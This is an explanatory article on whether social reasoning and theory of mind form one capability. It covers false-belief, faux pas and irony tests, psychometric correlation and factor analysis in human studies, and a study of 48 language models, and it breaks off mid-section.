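# Social reasoning in language models: one capability or a bundle of skills

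## What do tests of social reasoning ask, and what would make it one capability?

Social reasoning is the ability to work out what others believe, want, intend or feel, and to use the answer. Its best-studied part is theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees. Psychologists have since devised many tests for young children, autistic people and patients with schizophrenia, most of them short stories followed by a question. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving the same kinds of stories to large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

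Researchers often combine the results into a single figure. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,860 multiple-choice questions covering eight tests and 31 abilities. Averaged over the eight tests, GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 75.3 per cent and a group of graduate students 85.4. Such an average is informative about an untested skill only if the skills go together, so that models good at spotting a mistaken belief are also good at spotting hints, lies and hurt feelings. A few tests could then stand in for the rest. If the skills vary independently, the average describes little beyond performance on the benchmark's own questions. There is reason to doubt that the skills go together, since in people the same tests correlate only weakly. Whether they do matters in practice when a developer cites such a score in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough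 for a stated use.

### The tests

Most of the research is based on the false-belief task, which asks what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. Nadia puts her passport in a drawer and goes to lunch. While she is out, Tom moves it to the safe. Where will Nadia look for it? The right answer is the drawer, although the reader knows the passport is in the safe. As Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, the task often includes two control questions, about where the passport is now and where it was at the beginning. These help distinguish a reader who didn't follow the events from one who followed them but misjudged what Nadia believes.

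A second-order version tests whether the reader can follow what one person believes about another person's belief. This time Nadia watches through the window as Tom moves the passport, and Tom does not notice her. Where does Tom think Nadia will look? The answer is still the drawer, but now because Tom is wrong about what Nadia believes. Children usually pass the simple task between the ages of three and five and improve on the second-order one between five and six, according to *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020). Some of the added difficulty is social, and some comes from having to remember who was where and understand a sentence about one person's belief about another's.

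The faux pas task asks whether a speaker said something hurtful or awkward without knowing it. Omar has painted a picture for the office hallway. Ruth, a visitor, stops beside him and says, "Who on earth hung that ugly thing?" Four questions follow:

1. Did someone say something they should not have said? (Yes.)
2. What was it? (That the picture is ugly.)
3. Where does the picture hang? (In the hallway; this one checks comprehension.)
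4. Did Ruth know that Omar had painted it? (No.)

The reader must recognize two mental states, Ruth's ignorance and Omar's hurt, and know the unstated social norm that one does not insult a person's work to their face. The original rules require all four answers to be right. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) counted only the fourth, because several human participants had answered "no" to the first out of reluctance to blame a speaker who had merely forgotten something. The correct answer to the fourth question is always "no", so always answering "no" earns full marks on that question unless the test includes control stories without a faux pas. Shapira and colleagues used a set with 22 stories of each kind.

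Hinting and irony belong to pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In a hinting item, Lena reaches a closed door with a shopping bag in each hand and says to her neighbour, "I seem to have run out of hands." A correct answer includes both what she means and what she wants the neighbour to do, which is open the door. In an irony item, a train pulls in two hours late, a passenger says, "Marvellous, right on time," and the reader is asked whether he believed what he said. The reader has to know that two hours is a long delay, reverse the literal meaning and notice the mockery.

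In the Strange Stories, which Francesca Happé published in 1994, test-takers explain why a character says something that is not literally true. For example, a boy who dislikes his aunt's soup tells her after one spoonful that he is full. Strachan and colleagues gave each answer up to two points, depending on how fully it explained the remark and whether it did so in mental terms. "He did not want to hurt her feelings" therefore scores higher than "because of the soup", so the results depend on vocabulary and fluency as well as insight. One remedy is to add stories about physical events, which require the same sort of explanation but without reference to mental states. *Promoting Mentalizing in Pupils by Acting on Teachers* describes a study of schoolchildren that paired the two kinds of story.

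In intention tests, the reader must work out what someone was trying to do. For example, one boy knocks over a vase while groping for the light switch, another pushes a vase off a shelf, and the question is which boy meant to break his vase. Both vases break, so the reader must infer each boy's aim from the circumstances, with some help from knowledge of how accidents happen.

Perspective-taking can be visual or mental. For the visual form, suppose a card with a large M on it lies on a table between Ana and Ravi, the right way up for Ana. Ravi sees a W, and working that out takes mental rotation more than insight into Ravi. For the mental form, suppose a meeting is moved to three o'clock and Ravi never opens the email announcing the change. To judge whether he knows the new time, the reader has to track whether the information reached him. *ToMBench* leaves out visual perspective-taking because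 its questions are text.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses the term "auxiliary demands" for whatever a test requires besides the ability it targets, such as remembering a lot, understanding unfamiliar words, tracking more characters or knowing some physics. In one of its examples, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Making the bag transparent changes the right answer about what a passer-by believes, but a reader who fails may simply not have worked out what transparency implies. When Strachan and colleagues tried alterations of this kind on people, they failed on half of them. Tests can also demand familiarity with particular norms. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* reports a criticism from autism research that many of these tests are built on neurotypical ideas of proper behaviour, so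 people who do not share those ideas may score lower.

The demands of each test matter when judging whether social reasoning is one capability. Two tests may give similar results because both require theory of mind, or because both require a good memory for stories. They may also give different results because only one requires knowledge of a social norm that some test-takers lack.

### Sorting the tests by content

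The usual taxonomy of social reasoning abilities is ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space). Beaudoin and colleagues developed it after searching the literature from 1983 to 2019 for tests used with children under six. They found 220 distinct measures in 830 studies and sorted them into seven categories and 39 narrower abilities. Twenty-five of the measures span several categories.

| Category | One ability in it | Measures | Share of studies |
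|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Knowing that someone who missed a change still believes the old state of affairs | 49 | 75.5% |
| Emotions | Seeing that a person may hide a feeling | 37 | 23.9% |
| Desires | Seeing that two people may want different things | 26 | 21.4% |
| Percepts | Working out what someone sees from another position | 26 | 11.7% |
| Knowledge | Seeing that someone who did not look may not know | 25 | 19.6% |
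| Intentions | Seeing that the same result can come from different aims | 16 | 4.3% |
| Non-literal communication | Recognising irony, white lies and faux pas | 16 | 3.6% |

Three in four studies used a belief test, so much of what psychologists know about early theory of mind concerns false belief. Coverage is also uneven in benchmarks for language models, which Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) classified by the same categories in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*. ToMi and SocialIQa are both accepted as tests of theory of mind, but they have no category in common. ToMi, a large set of machine-written stories about moved objects, covers only beliefs, while SocialIQa, a set of about 38,000 crowdsourced questions on everyday situations, covers intentions and emotions but not beliefs.

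ATOMS sorts tests by what they are about, and the boundaries between its categories are a matter of judgement. Beaudoin and colleagues put each measure where it seemed to fit best, but noted that many would fit in several categories. Faux pas tests are classed as non-literal communication, although their key question is about a belief. Chen and colleagues divide their Strange Stories among five categories. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) treat pragmatics and theory of mind as two domains and ask how they are related. ATOMS instead defines part of pragmatics as a branch of theory of mind.

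Some researchers would count fewer tasks as tests of theory of mind. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* takes up a proposal that a real test must make people represent what is in another person's mind, even when it conflicts with their own view or with reality. False-belief tasks and Strange Stories qualify, but the popular Reading the Mind in the Eyes test does not. It asks people to choose a word for the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes, and they may only need to recognise the expression to do that.

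Beaudoin and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is not a unitary construct, largely because its parts appear at different ages, from infancy to adolescence. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because skills that develop at different ages can still be correlated. For example, children learn to add years before they learn algebra, but those who are better at addition may also be better at algebra. To find out whether skills go together, we have to compare scores on them, which a classification by content does not do.

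### How scores can share a factor

Suppose fifty language models each take several tests. The correlation between two tests, written r, measures how closely the models' scores on one follow their scores on the other. It is 1 when the scores rise together in a perfect line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that the other predicts. Agreement between tests that are supposed to measure the same thing is called convergent validity.

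A low correlation between two tests may mean that they measure separate skills, or only that the tests are unreliable, because measurement error lowers correlations. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that is not measurement error, and researchers estimate it in several ways. For the Eyes test, *Enhancing Pragmatic Communication in Healthy Aging* quotes an Italian validation that found 0.605 for how well the items agree with one another and 0.833 for how well the same people's scores agree across two sittings. An observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.6 can therefore show a correlation of at most 0.6, even if they measure exactly the same thing.

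The simplest account of why several tests correlate is the one-factor model. It supposes a latent factor, an unobserved quantity of which each language model has more or less:

score of model *i* on test *j* = (loading of test *j*) × (factor of model *i*) + (a part specific to that test)

A test's loading measures how strongly its score depends on the factor. If all scores and the factor have mean 0 and variance 1, and the specific parts are unrelated to the factor and to each other, then the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. This is because the correlation is the average, over all the models, of one score times the other, and every term with a specific part in it averages to zero.

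If tests of false belief, irony and faux pas each have a loading of 0.8 on a single shared factor, every pair correlates at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If each loading is 0.3, every pair correlates at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which researchers could not reliably distinguish from zero with a sample of fifty models. The loadings also determine how well the average of the three scores predicts a skill the tests don't cover. If a fourth test measures that skill and all four loadings are 0.8, the average correlates at 0.73 with the fourth test and predicts 54 per cent of the variation in it. If all four are 0.3, the correlation is 0.14 and the average predicts 2 per cent.

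Three tests can illustrate the one-factor model but provide little check on it, because one can nearly always find three loadings that reproduce their three correlations exactly. With four tests, the model has to reproduce six correlations from four loadings, so it can fail. For example, it requires that r₁₂ × r₃₄ equal r₁₃ × r₂₄. Even a good fit does not show that the factor is social.

### Four structures that could lie behind the scores

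One possibility is a social factor, something the social tests share with each other but not with tests of arithmetic or reading. Edward Thorndike had this kind of ability in mind when he coined the term "social intelligence" a century ago. If this factor exists, models that do well on irony would do better on faux pas than their general ability predicts, and a high score on a few social tests would be evidence of how a model would do on the others.

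Another possibility is that there is only a general factor, on which nearly all tests load, social or not. *Reflections and New Perspectives on Face Cognition as a Specific Socio-Cognitive Ability* quotes David Wechsler, who developed the best-known intelligence scales, for this view: "social intelligence is just general intelligence applied to social situations". Social tests would still correlate with each other, perhaps strongly, but they would correlate just as strongly with non-social tests of similar quality, and the correlations among social tests would disappear after controlling for general ability. A social score would still help predict untested social skills, but so would a mathematics score.

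In a third structure, social reasoning consists of several separate skills. Models might differ in how well they track beliefs and, independently, in how well they read tone. After controlling for general ability, scores on tests of different skills would be nearly uncorrelated, though scores on two tests of the same skill might be highly correlated. We could not then infer how well a model recognizes irony from a benchmark that tested only belief tracking.

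The remaining possibility is a composite, which is defined by its parts and does not cause them. A cost-of-living index, for example, rises when rents rise but does not push up the price of bread, and changing the basket of goods changes the index. Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, make the same distinction for general intelligence. On the reflective reading, a general ability exists and causes the scores, while on the formative reading the general factor is a summary of them. They favour a formative account called process overlap theory. It holds that any task draws on many small processes, some general (such as holding attention) and some specific (such as parsing a sentence), and that two tasks correlate to the extent that they share processes.

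High correlations between tests of social reasoning don't show that it is one capability, because overlapping processes can produce the same pattern as a single common cause. Correlations near zero would be strong evidence against a shared factor, if the tests are reliable. To tell a common cause from overlapping processes, researchers have to change something and see what else changes.

### Three kinds of evidence

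The evidence discussed so far is covariation across models, meaning which scores rise and fall together when many models take many tests. A second kind of evidence is shared machinery inside a single model. Tsvilodub and colleagues ask whether theory of mind and pragmatics use the same mechanisms in substantial part, which is called functional integration, or different ones, which is called functional specialization. Using a method from brain imaging, researchers look for units in the network that respond differently to stories about minds than to matched control stories. They can then switch those units off, which is called ablation, to see which abilities suffer. A third kind of evidence is carry-over, meaning whether training that improves a model at one skill also improves it at another. Hu and colleagues point to benchmarks that come close to testing this, including AGENT. There, a system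 may learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge, then be tested on scenes in which the short way leads through a hole in a wall. This is a narrower test than going from false belief to irony, because the situation changes but the principle stays the same.

The three can disagree. Larger models with more training data may get better at both beliefs and irony while using different units for each, so the scores covary without shared machinery. Scores can also fail to correlate when the machinery is shared, because if every model has it and passes every test, the scores don't vary. Strachan and colleagues found that people and language models both scored at ceiling on the standard false-belief stories, so there was no point in comparing them statistically. Carry-over can fail despite shared machinery if the training taught only the answer format of one test. It can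 also succeed for reasons that aren't specific to social reasoning, such as a general improvement in reading stories carefully.

A high average does not establish any of these. Covariation can only be measured across many models, and one model taking ten tests supplies only one score per test. An average of 80 per cent can come from 80 on each of three tests, or from 100, 100 and 40. In Chen and colleagues' results, GPT-4 scored above the human participants on false belief but ten points below them overall. The average also doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers. Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with a program that looks up stored products, which may score very well without doing any multiplication. Its makers can raise its score by adding each product it misses to the table, but this does not help it with products that nobody has entered.

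## Do people who do well on one social test do well on the others?

In adults, scores on different tests of theory of mind usually correlate positively, but so weakly that a person's score on one does little to predict their score on another. Psychologists disagree about whether this is because the tests measure separate skills or because they measure a single skill badly.

### How closely the tests agree

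Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a deliberately varied set of tasks to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. Among the adults, correlations between tasks ranged from −0.115 to 0.125, so no task predicted even 2 per cent of the variation in another. The children's scores were no more consistent. Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues, in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies*, summarise the results for four- and six-year-olds, whose scores on a group of false-belief tasks were not significantly associated with their understanding that people can hide their emotions, or with their scores on the faux pas test or the Eyes test of reading expressions.

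Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, report a weighted average correlation of 0.089 between the Eyes test and the Strange Stories across 27 samples of autistic and non-autistic people. The 99.9 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.001 to 0.178. Squaring the average gives 0.008, so scores on one test predict less than 1 per cent of the variation in scores on the other.

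Gernsbacher and Yergeau also list many studies in which other pairs of tests did not correlate significantly. Six studies found no significant correlation between the Eyes test and the faux pas test, and three found none between the Eyes test and the hinting task. The Strange Stories did not correlate significantly with the faux pas test in a sample of 123 non-autistic adults or in another of 61 autistic and 32 non-autistic people. This list is weaker evidence than the average, because a small study can miss a real correlation. In one sample of 53 people, for example, a correlation had to be above 0.27 to be significant.

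The broadest survey, *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024), is more favourable to the tests. It reviewed 273 studies with about 47,600 participants and found 75 different measures in use. Of the 93 correlations it collected between measures, 63 reached 0.19, the median correlation in research on individual differences. But a correlation of 0.19 means that one test predicts less than 4 per cent of the variation in another, and the reviewers deliberately counted in a way that favoured the tests. When a study reported several correlations between the parts of two tests, they used the largest and ignored its sign.

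The correlation between the same two tests can also differ considerably from one study to the next. In the review, it ranges from 0.14 to 0.42 for the Eyes test and the Strange Stories, and from −0.07 to 0.42 for the Eyes test and a false-belief test called the Imposing Memory Test. Some of this variation is chance, and some arises because researchers often change a test's stories, answer format or scoring but keep its name.

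Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024) object in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* that Warnell and Redcay chose tasks for variety, with no theory about which ones should be related. They chose their own measures with such a theory in mind and tested 207 students with an average age of 19. The students took the Eyes test, the Strange Stories and a false-belief test with long chains of beliefs about beliefs. They also described short animations in which triangles seem to coax or mock each other, and rated their own skill at seeing other people's points of view. The highest correlation, 0.27, was between the Strange Stories and the false-belief test. The Eyes test did not correlate above 0.11 with any other measure.

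### Are the tests just unreliable?

The main objection to these results is that the tests contain too much measurement error to reveal a shared ability. This objection has some merit. In the studies that Yeung and colleagues reviewed, the average reliability was 0.68 for both the Eyes test and the Strange Stories, and 0.55 for the hinting task. Montgomery and colleagues found reliabilities of only 0.48 for their Strange Stories and 0.31 for their ten-item Eyes test, so most of the variation in those scores was error.

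We can estimate how much difference this makes. Suppose each observed score is a true score plus an error, and the errors on two tests are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. The errors then add nothing to the covariance of the two tests, but they do increase the spread of each test's scores. Because a correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads, it comes out too low. Reversing the effect is called the correction for attenuation:

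true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the Eyes test and the Strange Stories each have a reliability of 0.6, the corrected average correlation is 0.089 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.15. With the average reliabilities from the review, it is 0.13. Even with the very low reliabilities that Montgomery and colleagues found, it rises only to 0.23, which means the tests share about 5 per cent of their variation. For a true correlation of 0.7 to show up as 0.089, the two tests would need reliabilities of about 0.13, far below any in these studies.

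The correction does more for some of the other pairs. This table applies it to the four performance tests that Montgomery and colleagues used.

| Pair of tests | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories and false belief | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Animations and false belief | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Animations and Strange Stories | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Eyes test and false belief | 0.11 | 0.24 |
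| Eyes test and Strange Stories | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Eyes test and animations | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The corrected correlations are less certain than they look, because the correction divides each one by a small number, which also magnifies its sampling error. For the Eyes test and the Strange Stories, the corrected 95 per cent confidence interval is about −0.16 to 0.57. That sample alone could not rule out a moderate correlation between the two tests, but the average over 27 samples makes one unlikely. Across the eight most widely used tests in the review, correction raised the number of correlations that reached 0.19 from 18 to 21 out of 27.

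Unreliability also cannot explain why some social tests correlate better with non-social tests than with each other. Measurement error weakens all of a test's correlations, whatever the other test measures. In *Theory of Mind Measurements and Mechanisms* (Navarro Garcia, 2021), 203 adults took three social tests and six intelligence tests. The Eyes test correlated at 0.24 with a questionnaire about awkward remarks in short stories, but at 0.41 with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete patterns of abstract shapes. Correction for attenuation raises these correlations to 0.33 and 0.54, which widens the gap.

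Ceiling effects are a separate problem. If almost everyone gets full marks, the few remaining differences may reflect a slip or a moment's inattention, and there is little variation for another test to predict. Yeung and colleagues found average scores above 85 per cent on at least one part of about half the measures for which they had data. The average was 87 per cent on the Strange Stories and 86 per cent on the faux pas test. In *A multidimensional normative framework for fine-grained social cognition assessment with the BCS*, all 129 adults got full marks on one part of a theory-of-mind test, so it is impossible to calculate a correlation between that part and any other test.

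When a test's questions are so easy that almost everyone gets them right, its scores can seem unrelated to scores on other tests. *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind in adolescence* reports correlations between a set of theory-of-mind stories for adults and an established test that uses pictures. Questions about one person's belief were so easy that scores barely varied, and they correlated at only 0.08 with the picture test. The correlation was 0.37 for harder questions, which asked about beliefs about beliefs, and 0.47 for the total score.

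This weakens the evidence from tests that adults find easy, including many of the studies with Strange Stories, but it does not explain all the weak correlations. The average score on the Eyes test was 72 per cent, well below the ceiling, and Montgomery and colleagues found weak correlations even though scores varied widely on every test they used.

### Can theory of mind be told apart from intelligence?

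Factor analysis examines the whole pattern of correlations at once. Navarro Garcia reports that Warnell and Redcay tried it on their adults' scores and found no clear structure, and that their samples of children were too small for it. Navarro Garcia's own study added intelligence tests, which can show whether the social tests have something in common that they do not share with tests of puzzles and vocabulary.

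Three of the six intelligence tests measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with puzzles about patterns in letters, numbers or shapes. The other three measured crystallized intelligence, or acquired knowledge, with questions on synonyms, antonyms and general facts. The social tests were the Eyes test, the questionnaire about awkward remarks and the director task, in which a figure behind a set of shelves asks for an object and the participant has to ignore any objects the figure cannot see.

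Navarro Garcia first used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher assigns tests to factors in advance and then checks how well the model reproduces the data. One common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, should be at least 0.90. A model with a single factor for all nine tests reached 0.73. A model with separate factors for theory of mind, fluid intelligence and crystallized intelligence reached 0.85. A model with two factors, one combining the social tests with fluid intelligence and the other for crystallized intelligence, reached 0.88. None of the models fitted well, and separating theory of mind from fluid intelligence did not improve the fit.

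In the three-factor model, every social test loaded only weakly (below 0.30) on the theory-of-mind factor. The estimated correlations between that factor and the two kinds of intelligence were above 1, which is impossible. Such estimates often arise when a model separates factors that the data do not distinguish.

Exploratory factor analysis lets each test load on any factor. When Navarro Garcia extracted three factors, the Eyes test and the director task each loaded at 0.31 on the same factor as the puzzles. The questionnaire about awkward remarks loaded at 0.84 on a factor of its own, but a factor with only one test is not evidence of a shared ability. A comparison with random data also suggested keeping only two factors.

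Three social tests is a small number for judging how theory of mind is organised, and other tests might have correlated more strongly with each other. The participants were paid online workers aged 18 to 69, and a wide age range can affect correlations. Still, the intelligence tests formed recognisable groups in the same sample, under the same conditions.

If social tests correlate with intelligence tests, one explanation is that general intelligence affects performance on both. Coyle and colleagues (2018) reached this conclusion from students' results on the ACT, an American college admissions test, and on two social tests. The general factor behind the mathematics, English and reading scores, known as *g*, strongly predicted performance on the social tests. The part of each score specific to its school subject added nothing to the prediction. They wrote that differences in theory of mind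 reflect "not much more than *g*".

Navarro and colleagues reanalysed a larger version of this dataset, with complete scores for 278 students. They first reproduced the original model, which fitted well. They then replaced the general factor with a composite of the three ACT scores and set the weight of one subject at a time to zero to see how much each contributed. The link with the social tests depended on the language-based subjects. On their account, students who did well on both the ACT and the social tests did so partly because both required reading and vocabulary, and the results can be explained without a general ability that causes every score.

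Other studies link scores on these tests to language skills. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite one in which vocabulary accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in Strange Stories scores, and another in which vocabulary and grammar accounted for nearly half of the variation on the Eyes test. A review cited by Montgomery and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.376 between language skills and advanced theory-of-mind tests, more than four times the average between the Eyes test and the Strange Stories. The review covered people of all ages, which probably raised its average.

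If general ability is a cause, any good measure of it should predict social scores about equally well. If it is a composite, how well it predicts them depends on what goes into it, and one made mostly of mathematics tests could do much worse than one made mostly of reading tests. Navarro and colleagues had only two social tests, so their data show little about how social skills relate to each other, but they do show that a correlation with "intelligence" can be largely a correlation with reading.

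### Evidence for more structure

A blog post, *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism*, disputes that weak correlations between tests count against theory of mind as a single ability. It argues that Gernsbacher and Yergeau compared tests of very different things, such as recognising an emotion in someone's eyes, explaining a character's remark and spotting a social blunder. On this view, weak correlations are to be expected, and the tests might still all draw on some underlying social factor.

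The post also says the evidence is selective. Gernsbacher and Yergeau claim that even false-belief tasks can fail to correlate with each other. According to the post, one of their sources concerns people with learning disabilities, another concerns cognitive decline in old age, and a third found no correlation between two classic tasks for children, although each of them correlated with a different theory-of-mind task. The post wrongly says that Gernsbacher and Yergeau leave out the comparison between the Strange Stories and the faux pas test, which it describes as the most closely related pair. They do report it.

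The critic is right that weakly correlated tests can share an underlying factor. Two tests that each have a loading of 0.3 on a shared factor correlate at 0.09, almost exactly the average for the Eyes test and the Strange Stories. But such a factor explains only 9 per cent of the variation in each test, and someone's score on one would be nearly useless for predicting their score on the other. To defend a general social ability this way, the critic has to concede that the tests are poor measures of it.

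Some groups of tests correlate more strongly. When Montgomery and colleagues analysed their five measures, the Strange Stories, the false-belief test and the animations formed one factor, with loadings between 0.62 and 0.69. These loadings somewhat overstate how closely the tests are related. Loadings of 0.62 and 0.67 would imply a correlation of 0.42 between the animations and the Strange Stories, but the observed correlation was 0.18. The difference arises because the method, which produces a "component matrix", mixes in variation specific to each test. Using only the three correlations gives loadings of about 0.36 for the animations, 0.51 for the Strange Stories and 0.53 for false belief. This factor is modest, but stronger than anything Warnell and Redcay found among their adults.

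Montgomery and colleagues call what the three tests share "protagonist perspective", because each test involves explaining or predicting what characters do in a story. Vocabulary does not seem to explain the connection. The correlation between the Strange Stories and the false-belief test fell only from 0.27 to 0.26 after the researchers controlled for vocabulary, attention, memory and social background. However, their analysis included no stories without mental states, so the shared ability may be following a story rather than understanding minds.

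The evidence for a shared factor is better in children. Yeung and colleagues cite studies that found a single theory-of-mind factor in early childhood, middle childhood and adolescence. Montgomery and colleagues describe a study of 466 children in the second to fourth grades, in which false-belief tasks, the Strange Stories and the Eyes test formed a social reasoning factor. Recognising breaches of social norms and reasoning about ambiguous situations each formed a separate factor, so a child who was good at working out beliefs was not necessarily as good at noticing rudeness.

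Pomareda, Devine and Apperly (2024), in *Mindreading quality versus quantity*, gave 128 psychology undergraduates two tasks with open-ended answers and scored each answer for how often it mentioned mental states and how well it fitted the situation. These can differ, since a person may talk a lot about what others think and get it wrong, or explain it well in a few words. A model with separate factors for quantity and quality and a model with a single factor both fitted acceptably. The researchers preferred two factors because they were related to other things in different ways. For example, more religious students mentioned mental states more often, but their answers tended to be less appropriate. The single factor predicted none of the social outcomes in the study.

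This finding is about how to score answers and doesn't link one social skill to another. It does suggest that correlations may be weak partly because scoring for words about mental states can rank the same people differently than scoring for accuracy.

Results from questionnaires are even more divided. *The common structure of mentalizing* (Asgarizadeh, Shoumali and Tahan, 2025) pooled the items of eight existing measures and found ten factors in three studies with 947 participants. But factors such as "Emotion/Impulse Dysregulation" concern how people understand and manage themselves as much as how they understand others. Self-ratings also barely correlate with performance. In the study by Montgomery and colleagues, students' ratings of their own perspective-taking correlated at −0.03 with the Eyes test and at 0.10 with both the Strange Stories and the false-belief test.

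### Mixed ages and control stories

A correlation can also arise from the mix of people in a sample. Suppose half of the participants are young children and half are adults, and that within each group the scores on two tests are completely unrelated. If the adults score two standard deviations higher on both tests, the correlation in the combined sample is 0.5. High scores on one test go with high scores on the other only because both identify the adults. More generally, if a fraction *p* of the sample belongs to one group, and the groups differ by *d*₁ standard deviations on the first test and *d*₂ on the second, the correlation due to the difference alone is

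*r* = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*₁*d*₂ ÷ √[(1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*₁²)(1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*₂²)]

When a sample combines children and adults, age differences may therefore explain the correlation between tests. Valuch and Kulke (2020), in *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, tested 35 children aged 12 or 13 and 54 adults aged 18 to 25. Across the combined group, the Eyes test correlated at 0.42 with Strange Stories about mental states. The adults did better on both tests, by about 0.9 standard deviations on the Eyes test and 0.4 on the stories. By the formula, these differences alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.07. The two tests also correlated within each age group, at 0.47 among the children and 0.34 among the adults, so age was not the main reason for the correlation in the combined group.

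The study also included control stories about physical events. The Eyes test correlated at 0.35 with these and at 0.42 with the Strange Stories, which are about minds, but a sample of 89 is too small to tell the two figures apart. Among the adults alone, the figures were 0.33 and 0.34. The two kinds of story correlated with each other at 0.59. Most of the link between the Eyes test and the Strange Stories could therefore be due to vocabulary, effort or general reasoning rather than a shared social ability.

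Some of the correlation between the Eyes test and the mental-state stories may still reflect social ability. Controlling for performance on the physical stories lowers it from 0.42 to 0.28 in the combined group, and from 0.34 to 0.19 among the adults. The 0.28 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.19 could be, because there were only 54 adults. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because a short set of physical stories measures general ability imperfectly, so controlling for it removes only part of that ability's effect.

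### From people to language models

We cannot conclude from these results that language models' scores on social tests will also correlate weakly. A correlation depends on who takes the tests as well as on what the tests measure. The students in the study by Montgomery and colleagues were close in age and education, and all of them had understood for years that people can hold false beliefs. They differed mainly in how fluently they reasoned about minds and how well they noticed subtle cues. Language models can differ much more, since some fail stories that a five-year-old would pass and others answer nearly all of them correctly. Model size could have the same effect as age, raising scores on every test at once.

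The weak correlations also do not show that people, let alone language models, use a separate process for each social skill. Adults might use the same process to understand beliefs and irony, and their scores could still correlate weakly because one test depends more on vocabulary and the other on memory.

A test's measurement properties also don't carry over from people to models. Reliability, for example, is higher when the test-takers differ more. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.6 in people, and a group of language models has three times the variance in true scores with the same error variance. The reliability among the models is then 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 0.4), or 0.82. If all the models score near the maximum, it could be close to zero. Yeung and colleagues warn researchers not to assume that a test works the same way even in different groups of people. One of their examples is a test based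 on a film about a dinner party of middle-class Germans, which viewers from other backgrounds may understand differently.

Psychologists have not shown that tests of false belief, irony and faux pas measure one ability in adults, so a developer cannot use the human evidence to justify averaging a model's scores on them. The justification has to come from the scores of language models themselves. This requires enough models to estimate the correlations, non-social control tests for comparison, and a check that the correlations persist among models of similar general ability.

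## Do language models that do well on one social test do well on the others?

Language models that do well on one social test generally do well on others. Models that score well on theory of mind also tend to score well on pragmatics, and the best and worst models are often the same from one social test to the next. But the main published correlation is between averages over many tests, and two such averages can correlate strongly even if the individual tests are almost unrelated. The evidence on single skills comes from few models and, in some cases, from as few as twenty questions.

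### A correlation between two averages

The largest study is by Tsvilodub and colleagues, who also looked for shared mechanisms inside the models. For the behavioural part, they tested 48 open models, which anyone can download, from seven families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The models ranged in size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training.

The researchers tested each model on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. The theory-of-mind datasets included stories about false beliefs, faux pas and emotions. The pragmatics datasets included irony, metaphor, indirect speech and replies that imply "yes" or "no" without stating it. All questions were multiple-choice, with two to six options. The researchers calculated the probability that a model gave to the words of each option, adjusted for the option's length, and counted the most probable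 option as the model's choice, so the models did not write out answers.

If theory of mind and pragmatics share mechanisms, the researchers reasoned, three things should be true:

1. Models with higher accuracy on theory of mind should have higher accuracy on pragmatics.
2. Once we know a model's family, size and type of training, it should not help to know whether a dataset tests theory of mind or pragmatics when predicting the model's accuracy on it.
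3. A model's accuracy on theory of mind should predict its accuracy on pragmatics better than its general language ability does.

The results agreed with all three. The correlation between the two averages was 0.68, so each predicts 46 per cent of the variation in the other. If the 48 models were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 0.49 to 0.81. The uncertainty is actually larger, because many of the models are the same system before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

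The second result is much weaker evidence. The researchers found no difference in accuracy between the two domains, but their estimate was imprecise. If models got 60 per cent of theory-of-mind questions right, the interval for pragmatics would run from about 42 to 75 per cent. Even equal accuracy would not show that the abilities are related, just as a class can find a French exam and a chess exam equally hard even if different pupils do well on each. The regression could not detect that pattern because it had no term that let some models be better at pragmatics and others at theory of mind. A fuller version with interactions between all the predictors failed to converge.

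To test the third prediction, the researchers measured language ability with two datasets. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, and SNLI tests whether it correctly classifies whether one sentence follows from another. After controlling for size and fine-tuning, the theory-of-mind average predicted accuracy on pragmatics significantly better than the language average did. This suggests that the two social averages share more than grammar and simple inference. However, the comparison is uneven because the theory-of-mind average covered 22 datasets and the language average only two.

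### How averaging raises a correlation

Averaging scores over many datasets largely cancels out what is specific to each dataset and leaves what the scores have in common.

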